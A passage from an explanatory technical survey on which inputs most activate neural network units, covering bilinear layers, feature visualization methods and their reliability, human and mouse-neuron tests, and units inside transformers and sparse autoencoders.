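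### Bilinear layers in trained networks

These exact solutions are of limited interest unless useful networks can be trained from such units. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposes building such networks with bilinear layers, whose hidden units each compute a product (w·x)(v·x). Any weighted sum of these units is a quadratic function xᵀQx, so every output of the layer has a top eigenvector as its preferred input.

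*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) tested the proposal on images and text. Its image classifiers consist of a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output layer. For handwritten digits, the top eigenvector of each class looks like a typical digit or a stroke specific to it. For the clothing photographs of Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors pick out important edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Few of the 512 eigenvalues per class are large, and keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks of the same size trained separately had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

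Pearce and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of Q, which acts on the embedded image Ex, and map them back to pixels with Eᵀ. The resulting pictures are not quite preferred images, because under a limit on the image's own length, the preferred input is the top eigenvector of EᵀQE. The two methods agree if the rows of E are orthonormal, but not in general.

The best test of the decomposition came from a public interpretability challenge to work out how a classifier labels digits. The known answer was that an image is labeled "true" if it resembles one particular handwritten 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on these labels, and the decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue whose eigenvector showed the target digit. The task suits this kind of layer unusually well because a squared response treats a pattern and its negative alike. Pearce and colleagues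 could not apply the method to the challenge's original network because it wasn't bilinear.

The pictures also showed that, when the network is trained without added noise, the eigenvectors put weight on pixels at the edge of the image that are almost never active. Pearce and colleagues used this flaw to build patterns by hand, confined to those pixels, that made the network misclassify digits.

In a small language model trained on children's stories, one output becomes active after words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It responds when a negation and a negative sentiment occur together, and hardly at all to either alone. This is the x₁x₂ pattern, which has eigenvalues ½ and −½. The output's two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example, but across many outputs in three models, an approximation with two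 eigenvectors usually had a correlation above 0.75 with the true value when the output was active. The preferred input in these cases is a list of activations entering the layer, not a text.

Using bilinear layers reduced accuracy only slightly. Pearce and colleagues trained small language models with bilinear layers and with two kinds of gated layer, ReGLU and SwiGLU, which apply an activation function to one of the two factors. A lower loss is better.

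| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

A SwiGLU model needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model's loss. Converting an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters to a bilinear one, by gradually removing its activation function during further training, raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with further training alone.

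Later results on the performance of bilinear layers are mixed but mostly encouraging. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports that bilinear networks play video games about as well as standard ones. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers sometimes perform worse than SwiGLU and proposes a modified activation function to fix this. A unit with that function is not exactly quadratic, so the eigenvector only approximates its preferred input.

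In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train a separate set of quadratic functions to describe its activations. In Qwen 3.5, one function responds to years and another to words related to the United States. They view the activations along three eigenvectors at once. This makes sense because, as in the complex-cell model, no single vector describes what a function responds to when several eigenvalues are large. Work of this kind is still rare. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts three substantive studies that use such methods for interpretability.

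### Cubes and second bilinear layers

With cubes in place of squares, a second-layer unit computes v₁(w₁·x)³ + v₂(w₂·x)³ + …. Instead of a matrix, we need a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers with one entry for every triple of pixels. The condition that the gradient points along x still defines eigenvectors, now of the tensor, and the preferred input is still one of them. But there can be far more to choose from. Cartwright and Sturmfels (2010), in *The Number of Eigenvalues of a Tensor*, proved that a symmetric tensor of order m on n pixels has at most

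((m − 1)ⁿ − 1)/(m − 2)

different eigenvalues with eigenvectors scaled to length 1, for m above 2, and that typical tensors reach this number if we count complex solutions. For cubes the bound is 2ⁿ − 1. A ten-by-ten image gives about 10³⁰, whereas a matrix of that size has 100.

This case also has a false local maximum, much like the two-filter ReLU example. The function 4x₁³ + 3x₂³ has a maximum of 4 at (1, 0) and a local maximum of 3 at (0, 1). It is still easy to solve because the filters are orthogonal. With orthonormal filters, the preferred input is always the filter whose connection is largest in absolute value, with the filter's sign reversed if that connection is negative.

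For general filters the problem is NP-hard. Hillar and Lim (2009), in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*, cite a construction by Nesterov that starts from a graph. It uses one pixel xᵢ for each node and one pixel yᵢⱼ for each pair of nodes that no edge joins, and adds up the products xᵢxⱼyᵢⱼ over those pairs. If α is the size of the largest group of nodes with no edges between them, the highest value over inputs of length 1 is

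√(2(1 − 1/α)/27)

Computing the maximum would therefore give us α, which is NP-hard to find. Cubic units can build this function, because four cubes make up each product:

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³

A second bilinear layer can cause the same difficulty. If the pixels are the nodes of a graph, the first layer can square each pixel and the second can add up xᵢ²xⱼ² over the edges. Hillar and Lim's analysis implies that the maximum of this sum over inputs of length 1 is ½(1 − 1/ω), where ω is the number of nodes in the graph's largest clique. For a triangle the maximum is ⅓, with all three pixels equally bright. Finding ω is also NP-hard. A single attention layer can go beyond quadratics. The bilinear version in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) is a polynomial of degree five.

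Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues met this limit in their SVHN networks, which have up to four bilinear layers. The networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth, though the researchers describe the accuracy as equal. They could not apply the eigenvector method directly to a three-layer network. But about 90% of the weight in its first two layers, measured by norm, belonged to products with a constant input, which are linear. They therefore traced the last layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels as if the earlier layers were linear. The resulting pictures look like digits, but they are approximations and are not guaranteed to be the network's preferred inputs.

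## How are deeper units visualized in practice, and how far can the pictures be trusted?

For most units above the first layer, researchers run gradient ascent and keep the best image it finds. The plain version works on small networks with small images but produces noise on larger networks, so later researchers added further conditions on the image. These conditions make the pictures easier to recognize but also change what the pictures show.

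### Gradient ascent from nine random starts

Erhan and colleagues started each search from an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1, then alternated between taking gradient steps and rescaling the image until the activation had almost stopped rising. They tested this on a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders (which learn to restore corrupted inputs), each with three hidden layers. They trained the networks on either 2.5 million distorted versions of the 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digits or 100,000 whitened 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For each second- and third-layer unit, they ran the search from nine random starts and kept the result with the highest activation.

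Most starting points led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. Results differed between starting points on 20-by-20 patches, and Erhan and colleagues suspected this was because those data are more complex than digits or 12-by-12 patches. They also fed each unit's picture to the other units and found that most pictures strongly activated only their own unit. Some third-layer pictures looked like pseudo-digits in the digit networks and like corners in the autoencoders trained on natural images.

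The agreement among starts doesn't contradict the worst-case hardness results, and it is weaker evidence of a true maximum than it may seem. If 10% of starts lead to a better maximum, nine starts will all miss it 39% of the time. The searches also began in a small part of the space of allowed images. Two large images with random pixel values between 0 and 1 are typically only about 41 degrees apart, because all their pixels are positive, whereas two random directions are nearly at right angles.

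### Noise, and what researchers did about it

According to *Feature Visualization*, plain gradient ascent on InceptionV1 produces images full of fine patterns that look meaningless but activate the unit strongly. Tuning the step size doesn't remove them. They seem to come partly from layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also resemble adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

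A noisy image can still be a correct solution to the original problem, since a unit may respond more strongly to speckle than to any photograph. Researchers reject such images because they want to know what the unit responds to in photographs. They have three main ways to steer the search towards more natural images.

One way to suppress noise in the image is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly at every step. This also suppresses real edges. We can see the effect on a first-layer unit, where we know the right answer. For w = (3, −4), maximizing w·x − 0.5‖x‖² gives (3, −4), the weight vector itself. If we also subtract the smoothness penalty 2(x₁ − x₂)², the best input becomes (−0.11, −0.89). The first pixel is now negative although its weight is positive.

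Another way is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes get stronger. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. For a first-layer unit, averaging the pre-activation over random shifts equals using an average of shifted filters, so the picture is a blurred copy of the weights. If the filter has alternating light and dark vertical stripes one pixel wide, and half the shifts move the image one pixel sideways while the other half leave it in place, the average is blank except at the border.

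The third way is to use a generator, a separate network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Gradient ascent then changes those numbers instead of the pixels. This gives the most realistic pictures, but as *Feature Visualization* notes, it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. For example, if the generator has learned to draw eyes only as part of faces, the picture for a unit that responds to eyes alone will show a face.

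Erhan and colleagues searched for the image of a given length that activates a unit most. With these additions, later methods search only among images that are smooth, that still activate the unit when shifted, or that a generator can draw. The narrower search may be more useful, but a recognizable picture no longer shows that the unit responds more strongly to recognizable images than to noise.

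*Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum. At one end is an unrestricted search, which produces adversarial noise. At the other is a search through real photographs, which may not show whether a unit responds to a bird or to the branch it sits on. The case for synthetic pictures is that they can separate what causes a unit's response from what tends to appear alongside the cause.

### Several pictures of the same unit

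A single picture can also mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a unit. To address this, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, collected the 1,000 validation images or patches that most activated each hidden unit and grouped them by the activations they produced in the unit's layer. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and started gradient ascent from each average.

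For an output unit that represents grocery stores, starting from averaged photographs gave separate pictures of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front. Hidden units at every level also had several different pictures, with more variety in higher layers. This suggests another reason for caution about Erhan and colleagues' nine starts, because random images may all lead to one pattern even when others also activate the unit. However, starting from averaged photographs pulls the result towards those photographs.

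Some of the pictures made for the grocery-store unit activated another output unit more strongly, such as the one for figs or custard apples. Nguyen and colleagues say that a search without the smoothness penalty and random shifts would surely have made the grocery-store unit the most active. The pictures are therefore a compromise between activating the unit and looking natural.

*Feature Visualization* uses a simpler method, which optimizes several images at once and rewards them for differing from one another. For one unit, a single optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. The dataset images broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The reward for variety can also add details unrelated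 to the unit, such as stray eyes.

### Recent versions of the method

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* combines random transformations with a search over waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase), and the search adjusts these two values for 1,000 steps. On visual inspection, the pictures for MobileNet, a small image classifier, show edges and stripes in early layers, grids and honeycombs in middle layers, and fur-like and eye-like textures in later layers.

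MACO, a method that Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and searches only over the phases. With this limit, a first-layer unit's preferred input has a closed form again. The dot product w·x is proportional to

|W₁||X₁| cos(α₁ − β₁) + |W₂||X₂| cos(α₂ − β₂) + …

where |Wₖ| and αₖ are the magnitude and phase of wave k in the weights, and |Xₖ| and βₖ are those in the image. Since |Xₖ| is fixed, the best image gives every wave the same phase as in the weights. The picture thus keeps the phases of the weights and discards their magnitudes, much as a brightness cap keeps only their signs.

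Researchers now also apply these methods to targets other than single units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximize the summed activation of several units that contribute to a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a network's activations, using random transformations and penalties on image size and roughness. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) generates images for small regions of the human brain, using network models that predict brain-scan responses.

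*VITAL* (2025) instead matches the distribution of activations that real images produce. In a study with 58 participants, its pictures did better than those of other methods on three tasks. In one task, participants rated how well a picture of a hidden unit reflected real images that strongly activate the unit. Because the method designs its pictures to produce activations like those of real images, a high rating on that task is not independent evidence that the pictures show what causes the unit to respond.

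### Exact search

For small ReLU networks, we don't have to rely on gradient ascent. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, rewrote the search as a problem that standard optimization software can solve exactly. For each ReLU unit with input y, output p and an extra variable s, they required

w·y + b = p − s, with p ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

They also added a yes-or-no variable that forces either p or s to be zero. Without it, a pre-activation of 2 could be written as 7 − 5, and the unit's output would be 7 instead of 2. All other conditions are linear, including the requirement that every pixel be between 0 and 1.

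A solver for such problems can let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the activation for a whole group of cases. If the bound is below the best activation found so far, the solver discards the group. Fischetti and Jo sped this up by first calculating, layer by layer, how large each p and s can get.

Their digit classifier had three hidden layers of eight units and an accuracy of 93%. For every unit, the solver found a provably optimal image within a second. A preliminary version of gradient ascent often found no image with an activation above zero, which can happen when a ReLU unit is inactive at the starting image.

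The optimal images showed no recognizable pattern. This could mean that the familiar look of synthetic pictures comes from the added conditions, but the limit on pixel values also partly explains the lack of a pattern. For a third-layer unit in this network, 16 earlier units determine the linear region, so there is always an optimal image in which at most 16 of the 784 pixels are grey and the rest are pure black or white, as in the first-layer solution under the same limit. A limit on Euclidean length might have given smoother pictures.

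Exact search slows quickly as networks grow. Fischetti and Jo timed it on a related problem, finding the smallest change that makes a network misread a digit. With 70 hidden units, the solver finished within five minutes in 67% of cases with improved bounds and in 7% without them. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden units took an hour or more. A single layer of a large image classifier can have 512 channels, each repeated at many positions. For larger networks, Fischetti and Jo suggest finding a good image with a fast method such as gradient ascent and then using the solver to improve it.

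### Pictures that can be made to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone who controls a network can choose what its synthetic pictures look like. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from images produced during gradient ascent and makes units behave differently on the two. This let them swap the pictures of the last layer's units or replace them with an arbitrary image, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

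They used another method on ResNet-50, also an image classifier. Synthetic pictures usually activate units far more than photographs do, so they added components that stay off for photographs and switch on only at those higher activations. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy. An auditor who receives a network from somebody else therefore can't rely on such pictures alone.

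Using real photographs instead of synthetic pictures doesn't solve this problem. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained the image classifier AlexNet to keep its outputs while changing which photographs activate its units most. In one layer, they replaced nearly all the top photographs for the units shown in the paper, and accuracy dropped by less than half a percentage point. They could also put goldfish among the top photographs for many unrelated units. In another test, they made the top photographs look more balanced between men and women, while the model's measured bias hardly changed.

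The synthetic pictures stayed largely the same in the first two attacks. One still suggested cats when most of the unit's top photographs were goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean synthetic pictures are more robust, because the attacks did not target them. But comparing the two kinds of picture can reveal some manipulation.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered network, InceptionV1. For each class, they compared the activations produced by the synthetic picture with those produced by real photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and then rose. A synthetic picture of a cat can therefore activate the cat unit through largely different earlier units than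 a photograph of a cat does.

One reply is that a picture meant to isolate the cause of a response should differ from a photograph, which also contains a background. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features but argue that the similarity should be high in layers that respond to parts of objects. The test covers only output units and one visualization method, so we can't infer from it how well pictures of hidden units would perform.

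### What the maximum says about the rest of the function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what such pictures could tell us in principle. Suppose we know which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and both of those values, and we want to predict its activation for a new image. If we always guess the midpoint, we are never wrong by more than half the range. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any prediction method, there is a unit with the same two images and values for which the method is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

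Knowing that the function is piecewise linear, monotone or convex doesn't give us the guarantee either, and neither does knowing even that it is a weighted sum of two or more pixels plus a constant. The guarantee exists only if the function is constant or the sum includes just one pixel. If we know that the function changes slowly enough, we can at least tell whether a new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

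The result for weighted sums is compatible with the first-layer formula because the two limit the input differently. The formula recovers the direction of the weights when the input's norm is bounded, but Geirhos and colleagues let every pixel range from 0 to 1, so the best image shows only the signs of the weights. For example, 3x₁ − 4x₂ and 6x₁ − x₂ − 3 both have a maximum of 3 at (1, 0) and a minimum of −4 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) they give −1 and 2.

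Under a limit of 1 on Euclidean length, the same information determines a first-layer pre-activation completely. If u is the preferred input, m the midpoint between the highest and lowest values and h half the range, then the pre-activation is

z = m + h(u·x)

because m is the bias, h is ‖w‖ and u is w/‖w‖. Nothing like this holds for deeper units. ReLU(4x₁) and the earlier two-filter unit, ReLU(4x₁) + ReLU(−3x₁ + x₂), both have a maximum of 4 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, −1). At (−0.95, 0.32), the first gives 0 and the second gives 3.16.

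Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and advise combining them with other methods. *Feature Visualization* had already said that the pictures will never give "a completely satisfactory understanding" by themselves. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all units, but the pictures could still help people make good predictions about most units in a trained network.

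### Whether people can predict activations from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well synthetic pictures and photographs help people predict what activates a unit in InceptionV1. Participants saw one of these two kinds of reference image for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A follow-up experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

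The task somewhat favours photographs, since the images to be judged are photographs too. It also doesn't test the main argument for synthetic pictures, that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked participants which would activate the unit more (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). The study involved 323 crowdsourced participants, and each person in the main comparison saw only one type of reference image.

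Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic pictures, 66% to 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image, and 60% without reference images. A simple rule, leaving the main object uncovered, scored 63%. The synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs in this experiment, even though the task was designed to reveal an advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues note that they tested only squares of one size, which can't always cover exactly the part of the image that matters.

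Newer pictures, such as those made with MACO, may do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the same kind of task with 174 participants to compare MACO pictures with the older pictures and with no pictures, on three networks. The type of picture significantly affected the odds of a correct choice. But the units came from the output layer, where each represents a known class, so the result may not carry over to hidden units.

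Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task that Borowski and colleagues used. Participants also see images that activate the unit very little, so they can find the right answer by elimination. To test this, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

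This makes comparisons between networks unreliable. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks with this task and found that larger models and datasets didn't make units easier to understand. Participants scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, however, the transformer's gain is larger, at 27 points against 23 for ResNet-50.

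This flaw probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues compared the two within one network, and photographs also did better, by 73% to 65%, when participants saw only one strongly activating image and had nothing to eliminate with. In their new study, Colin and colleagues showed people a synthetic picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active. That fits the advice to combine methods, but it doesn't show how much the synthetic picture contributes.

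### A test on real neurons

Neuroscience offers a different test, because a picture computed from a model can be shown to the real neuron. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues did this in the primary visual cortex of five mice. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each mouse while it viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They also trained a version without the network's internal non-linearities, which gave each neuron a linear filter comparable to a first-layer weight vector.

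For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they used gradient ascent on the convolutional model to search for the image with the highest predicted response. Different starting points gave similar results. Over the following days, they showed these images to the same mice, all with the same average brightness and root-mean-square contrast. Fixing the contrast fixes the Euclidean length of the image after its average brightness is subtracted, so this is the usual length limit.

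If these neurons behaved like first-layer units with a monotone activation function, no image of that length could produce a stronger response than the linear filter. But most neurons responded more strongly to the synthesized image.

| Compared with | Neurons tested | Higher response to the synthesized image | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
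| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The synthesized images often contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes instead of simple stripes. Walker and Sinz tested whether the images were merely better estimates of each neuron's linear filter. When used as linear filters, the images predicted the neurons' responses less well than the original filters did, so the images' advantage seems to come from the neurons' non-linearity.

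This is stronger evidence than a picture that looks convincing, because the neurons' responses could have failed to match the model's predictions. The synthesized images usually outperformed the alternatives, but this doesn't establish that they were the best possible. The researchers also selected neurons that responded reliably and whose responses both models predicted reasonably well, so the method may work less well on other neurons.

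A later study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, uses the same approach to look for changes to an image that don't affect a neuron's response. As with Berkes and Wiskott's complex-cell model, we can't tell from the single best image how many others would excite the neuron almost as strongly.

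## Does the formula apply inside language models and vision transformers?

The formula w/‖w‖ gives a preferred image only if the unit takes pixels as input and its pre-activation is linear in them. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, have very few such units. But every unit takes some vector as input, and the formula often still gives the input direction that activates the unit most.

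### Image patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch embedding. Each number is a weighted sum of the patch's colour values (16 × 16 × 3 = 768 for a patch of that size), with no activation function, so the formula is exact. We can display the weights as a small colour picture. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that depends only on where the patch is, so, like a bias, it doesn't change the preferred patch.

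*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, shows the top principal components of these filters instead of the filters. The components look like plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch. Each component is a weighted sum of filters, so when scaled to length 1, it is the preferred patch of the same weighted sum of embedding entries.

The next step, attention, replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of vectors computed from all positions, and the weights depend on the image. Suppose an image has two one-pixel patches with values p and q, and attention gives p the weight e^(p²)/(e^(p²) + e^(pq)) and q the rest. The average is 0.73 for the image (1, 0) and 1.96 for (2, 0). Doubling the pixels more than doubles the average, so the result isn't linear in the pixels.

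The first units with an activation function come after this step, in a feed-forward layer. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) notes that they use the GELU. Finding their preferred images takes a search, as it does for a second-layer unit in an ordinary network.

### Tokens

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses a table to replace each token with a vector, called its embedding. Tokens are discrete, so we can't scale an input to length 1 or adjust it in small steps.

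If a unit took a single token's embedding e as its input, we could find its preferred token by calculating w·e for every token in the vocabulary. Here is an example with w = (3, −4) and a three-token vocabulary.

| Embedding e | w·e | Angle to w |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 3.5 | 8° |
| (4, −1) | 16 | 39° |
| (−1, 2) | −11 | 170° |

The second token activates the unit more strongly than the first because its embedding is longer, although the first token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as w. The formula would give the embedding (0.6, −0.8), which no token has.

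We can also write a token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. The pre-activation is linear in this list, with the scores w·e as weights. Picking the token with the highest score resembles the solution for images whose absolute pixel values sum to at most 1, where the best input uses only one pixel.

A computer can score 100,000 tokens in well under a second. But those tokens can form 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts, and once attention has mixed the positions, we can't find the highest-scoring text by choosing each token separately.

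### The vector that enters a layer

We can treat any unit as a first-layer unit if we take the vector entering its layer as the input. Its pre-activation is linear in that vector, so the first-layer proof applies at any depth.

The preferred input, w/‖w‖, is then a direction in activation space instead of an image or a text. There may be no image or text that produces it, and there is no natural way to arrange a list of 4,096 activations as a picture. To interpret the direction, researchers have to compare it with something they can read, such as token embeddings or texts that produce nearby vectors.

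In a transformer, this vector comes from the residual stream, a running total kept at each position. Every layer adds its output to the total. Most transformers normalize the total before a layer uses it, which changes the formula.

### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, write the most common kind of normalization, RMSNorm, as

RMSNorm(x) = √d (x/‖x‖) ⊙ g

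where d is the number of entries in x, g is a learned list of multipliers called the gain, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The pre-activation of a unit with weights w and bias b is then

√d (g ⊙ w)·x/‖x‖ + b = √d ‖g ⊙ w‖ cos θ + b

where θ is the angle between x and g ⊙ w. The length of x cancels out, so we don't need a norm limit. Every positive multiple of g ⊙ w is a preferred input, and the highest pre-activation is √d ‖g ⊙ w‖ + b. (In practice, software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes longer inputs very slightly better.)

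For example, if w = (3, −4) and g = (2, 0.5), then g ⊙ w = (6, −2). Any input in that direction gives a pre-activation of 8.94 when the bias is zero, whereas the normalized weight vector, (0.6, −0.8), gives 7.35. Ignoring the gain therefore gives the wrong direction unless all the entries of g are equal and positive.

Normalization can also change which token activates a unit most. With a gain of 1 for both entries, the first token in the table gives 7.0 after normalization and the second gives 5.5, because only the angle between the token's vector and the unit's weight vector now affects the result.

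It also makes the GELU's exception to the formula less likely, because the exception requires the highest pre-activation to be negative. With 4,096 entries, √d is 64, so the bias would have to be below −64‖g ⊙ w‖.

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of x's entries from each entry. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes this as a projection onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm then rescales the result, multiplies it by a gain and adds a learned constant vector, which acts as another bias.

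After the subtraction, the entries of x sum to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of g ⊙ w makes no difference to the dot product. We can therefore replace g ⊙ w with

u = g ⊙ w minus the mean of its entries

By the same argument as before, the preferred inputs are the positive multiples of u, with any constant added to all entries. For example, if g ⊙ w = (6, −2, 2), its mean is 2 and u = (4, −4, 0). The inputs (4, −4, 0), (5, −3, 1) and (9, 1, 5) all give the maximum. If all the entries of g ⊙ w are equal, u is zero and the unit has the same pre-activation for every input.

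### Gated units

In many current language models, the feed-forward units are gated. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each SwiGLU unit has two weight vectors for its input, a gate vector w₁ and a linear input vector w₂, and computes

Swish(w₁·x)(w₂·x)

where Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z. A third vector, w₃, determines what the unit adds to the residual stream.

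Neither w₁ nor w₂ alone gives the unit's preferred input. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the two vectors in 12 language models and found that most pairs were nearly at right angles. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, an input along either vector gives zero activation, because the other vector's factor is zero.

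For w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the preferred input of length 1 is about (0.74, 0.67), with an activation of 0.337. Without the sigmoid factor, the unit would be a product of two linear functions, and its preferred inputs would be (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). The SwiGLU unit's activations at these inputs are 0.335 and 0.165, so only the first is close to the maximum. Searching for the exact preferred input isn't difficult, because the activation depends only on two dot products and there is always a preferred input in the plane of w₁ and w₂.

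"Preferred" has a less clear meaning for these units than for ordinary ones, because their activation can also be strongly negative, in which case the unit subtracts w₃ instead of adding it. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, changing the signs of both w₂ and w₃ leaves the unit's effect on the network the same. But it moves the preferred input in the example from (0.74, 0.67) to (0.74, −0.67). For a gated unit we should therefore look at the inputs with the lowest activation as well as those with the highest.

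Gerstner and Schütze also found units whose two vectors seem to represent the same concept even though the vectors are nearly at right angles. This is possible because, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each only 45 degrees from a concept that lies along (1, 1). One unit in OLMo-7B makes the word "well" more likely when both vectors indicate that "well" is already a candidate for the next word. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" and suggest that it makes detection more precise. A single vector (1, 0) gives a positive response on half the plane, but the gate and linear input are both positive on only a quarter of it.

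### Sparse autoencoders

Ng's formula described a sparse autoencoder trained on image patches. Researchers now train similar networks on the activations of language models, usually with many more hidden units than inputs. They hope that each hidden unit, or feature, will correspond to one understandable concept. For an activation vector x, feature i and the reconstruction of x are

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − m) + bᵢ)

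x̂ = m + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where m is a learned centre. The encoder direction wᵢ determines when the feature switches on, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The feature is a first-layer unit with respect to x, so among vectors at distance 1 from m, the one that activates it most is m + wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖.

The formula can fail in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k features with the highest pre-activations and set the others to zero. Suppose k = 1, both m and the biases are zero, and two features have encoder directions (1, 0) and (2, 1). The formula gives (1, 0) as the first feature's preferred input, but at that input the first feature's pre-activation is 1 and the second's is 2, so the first is set to zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a related problem in which a feature has a correct decoder direction but is almost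 never active, because other features have higher pre-activations.

Most of these autoencoders take the residual stream before normalization, so they still need a norm limit. Naihin and Stambler argue that this is a flaw, because a long vector can switch on a feature that it matches poorly, while the model's own layers discard the length. Swapping the directions of two tokens' activation vectors changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. They replaced the dot product with

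‖x − m‖^a cos θ

where θ is the angle between x − m and wᵢ, and let training choose a. At a = 1 this is the usual score for an encoder vector of length 1, and at a = 0 only the direction matters. For any a, the best direction at a fixed distance from m is still wᵢ.

For the language model Qwen3-8B, the learned value of a was about 0.26, or about 0.08 on average when each feature had its own a. With the second version, the best single feature for a concept identified it with an average accuracy of 81.3% over eight tasks, compared with 66.7% for the standard score. The standard score did better on sentiment, where length may carry useful information.

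### What switches a feature on and what it writes

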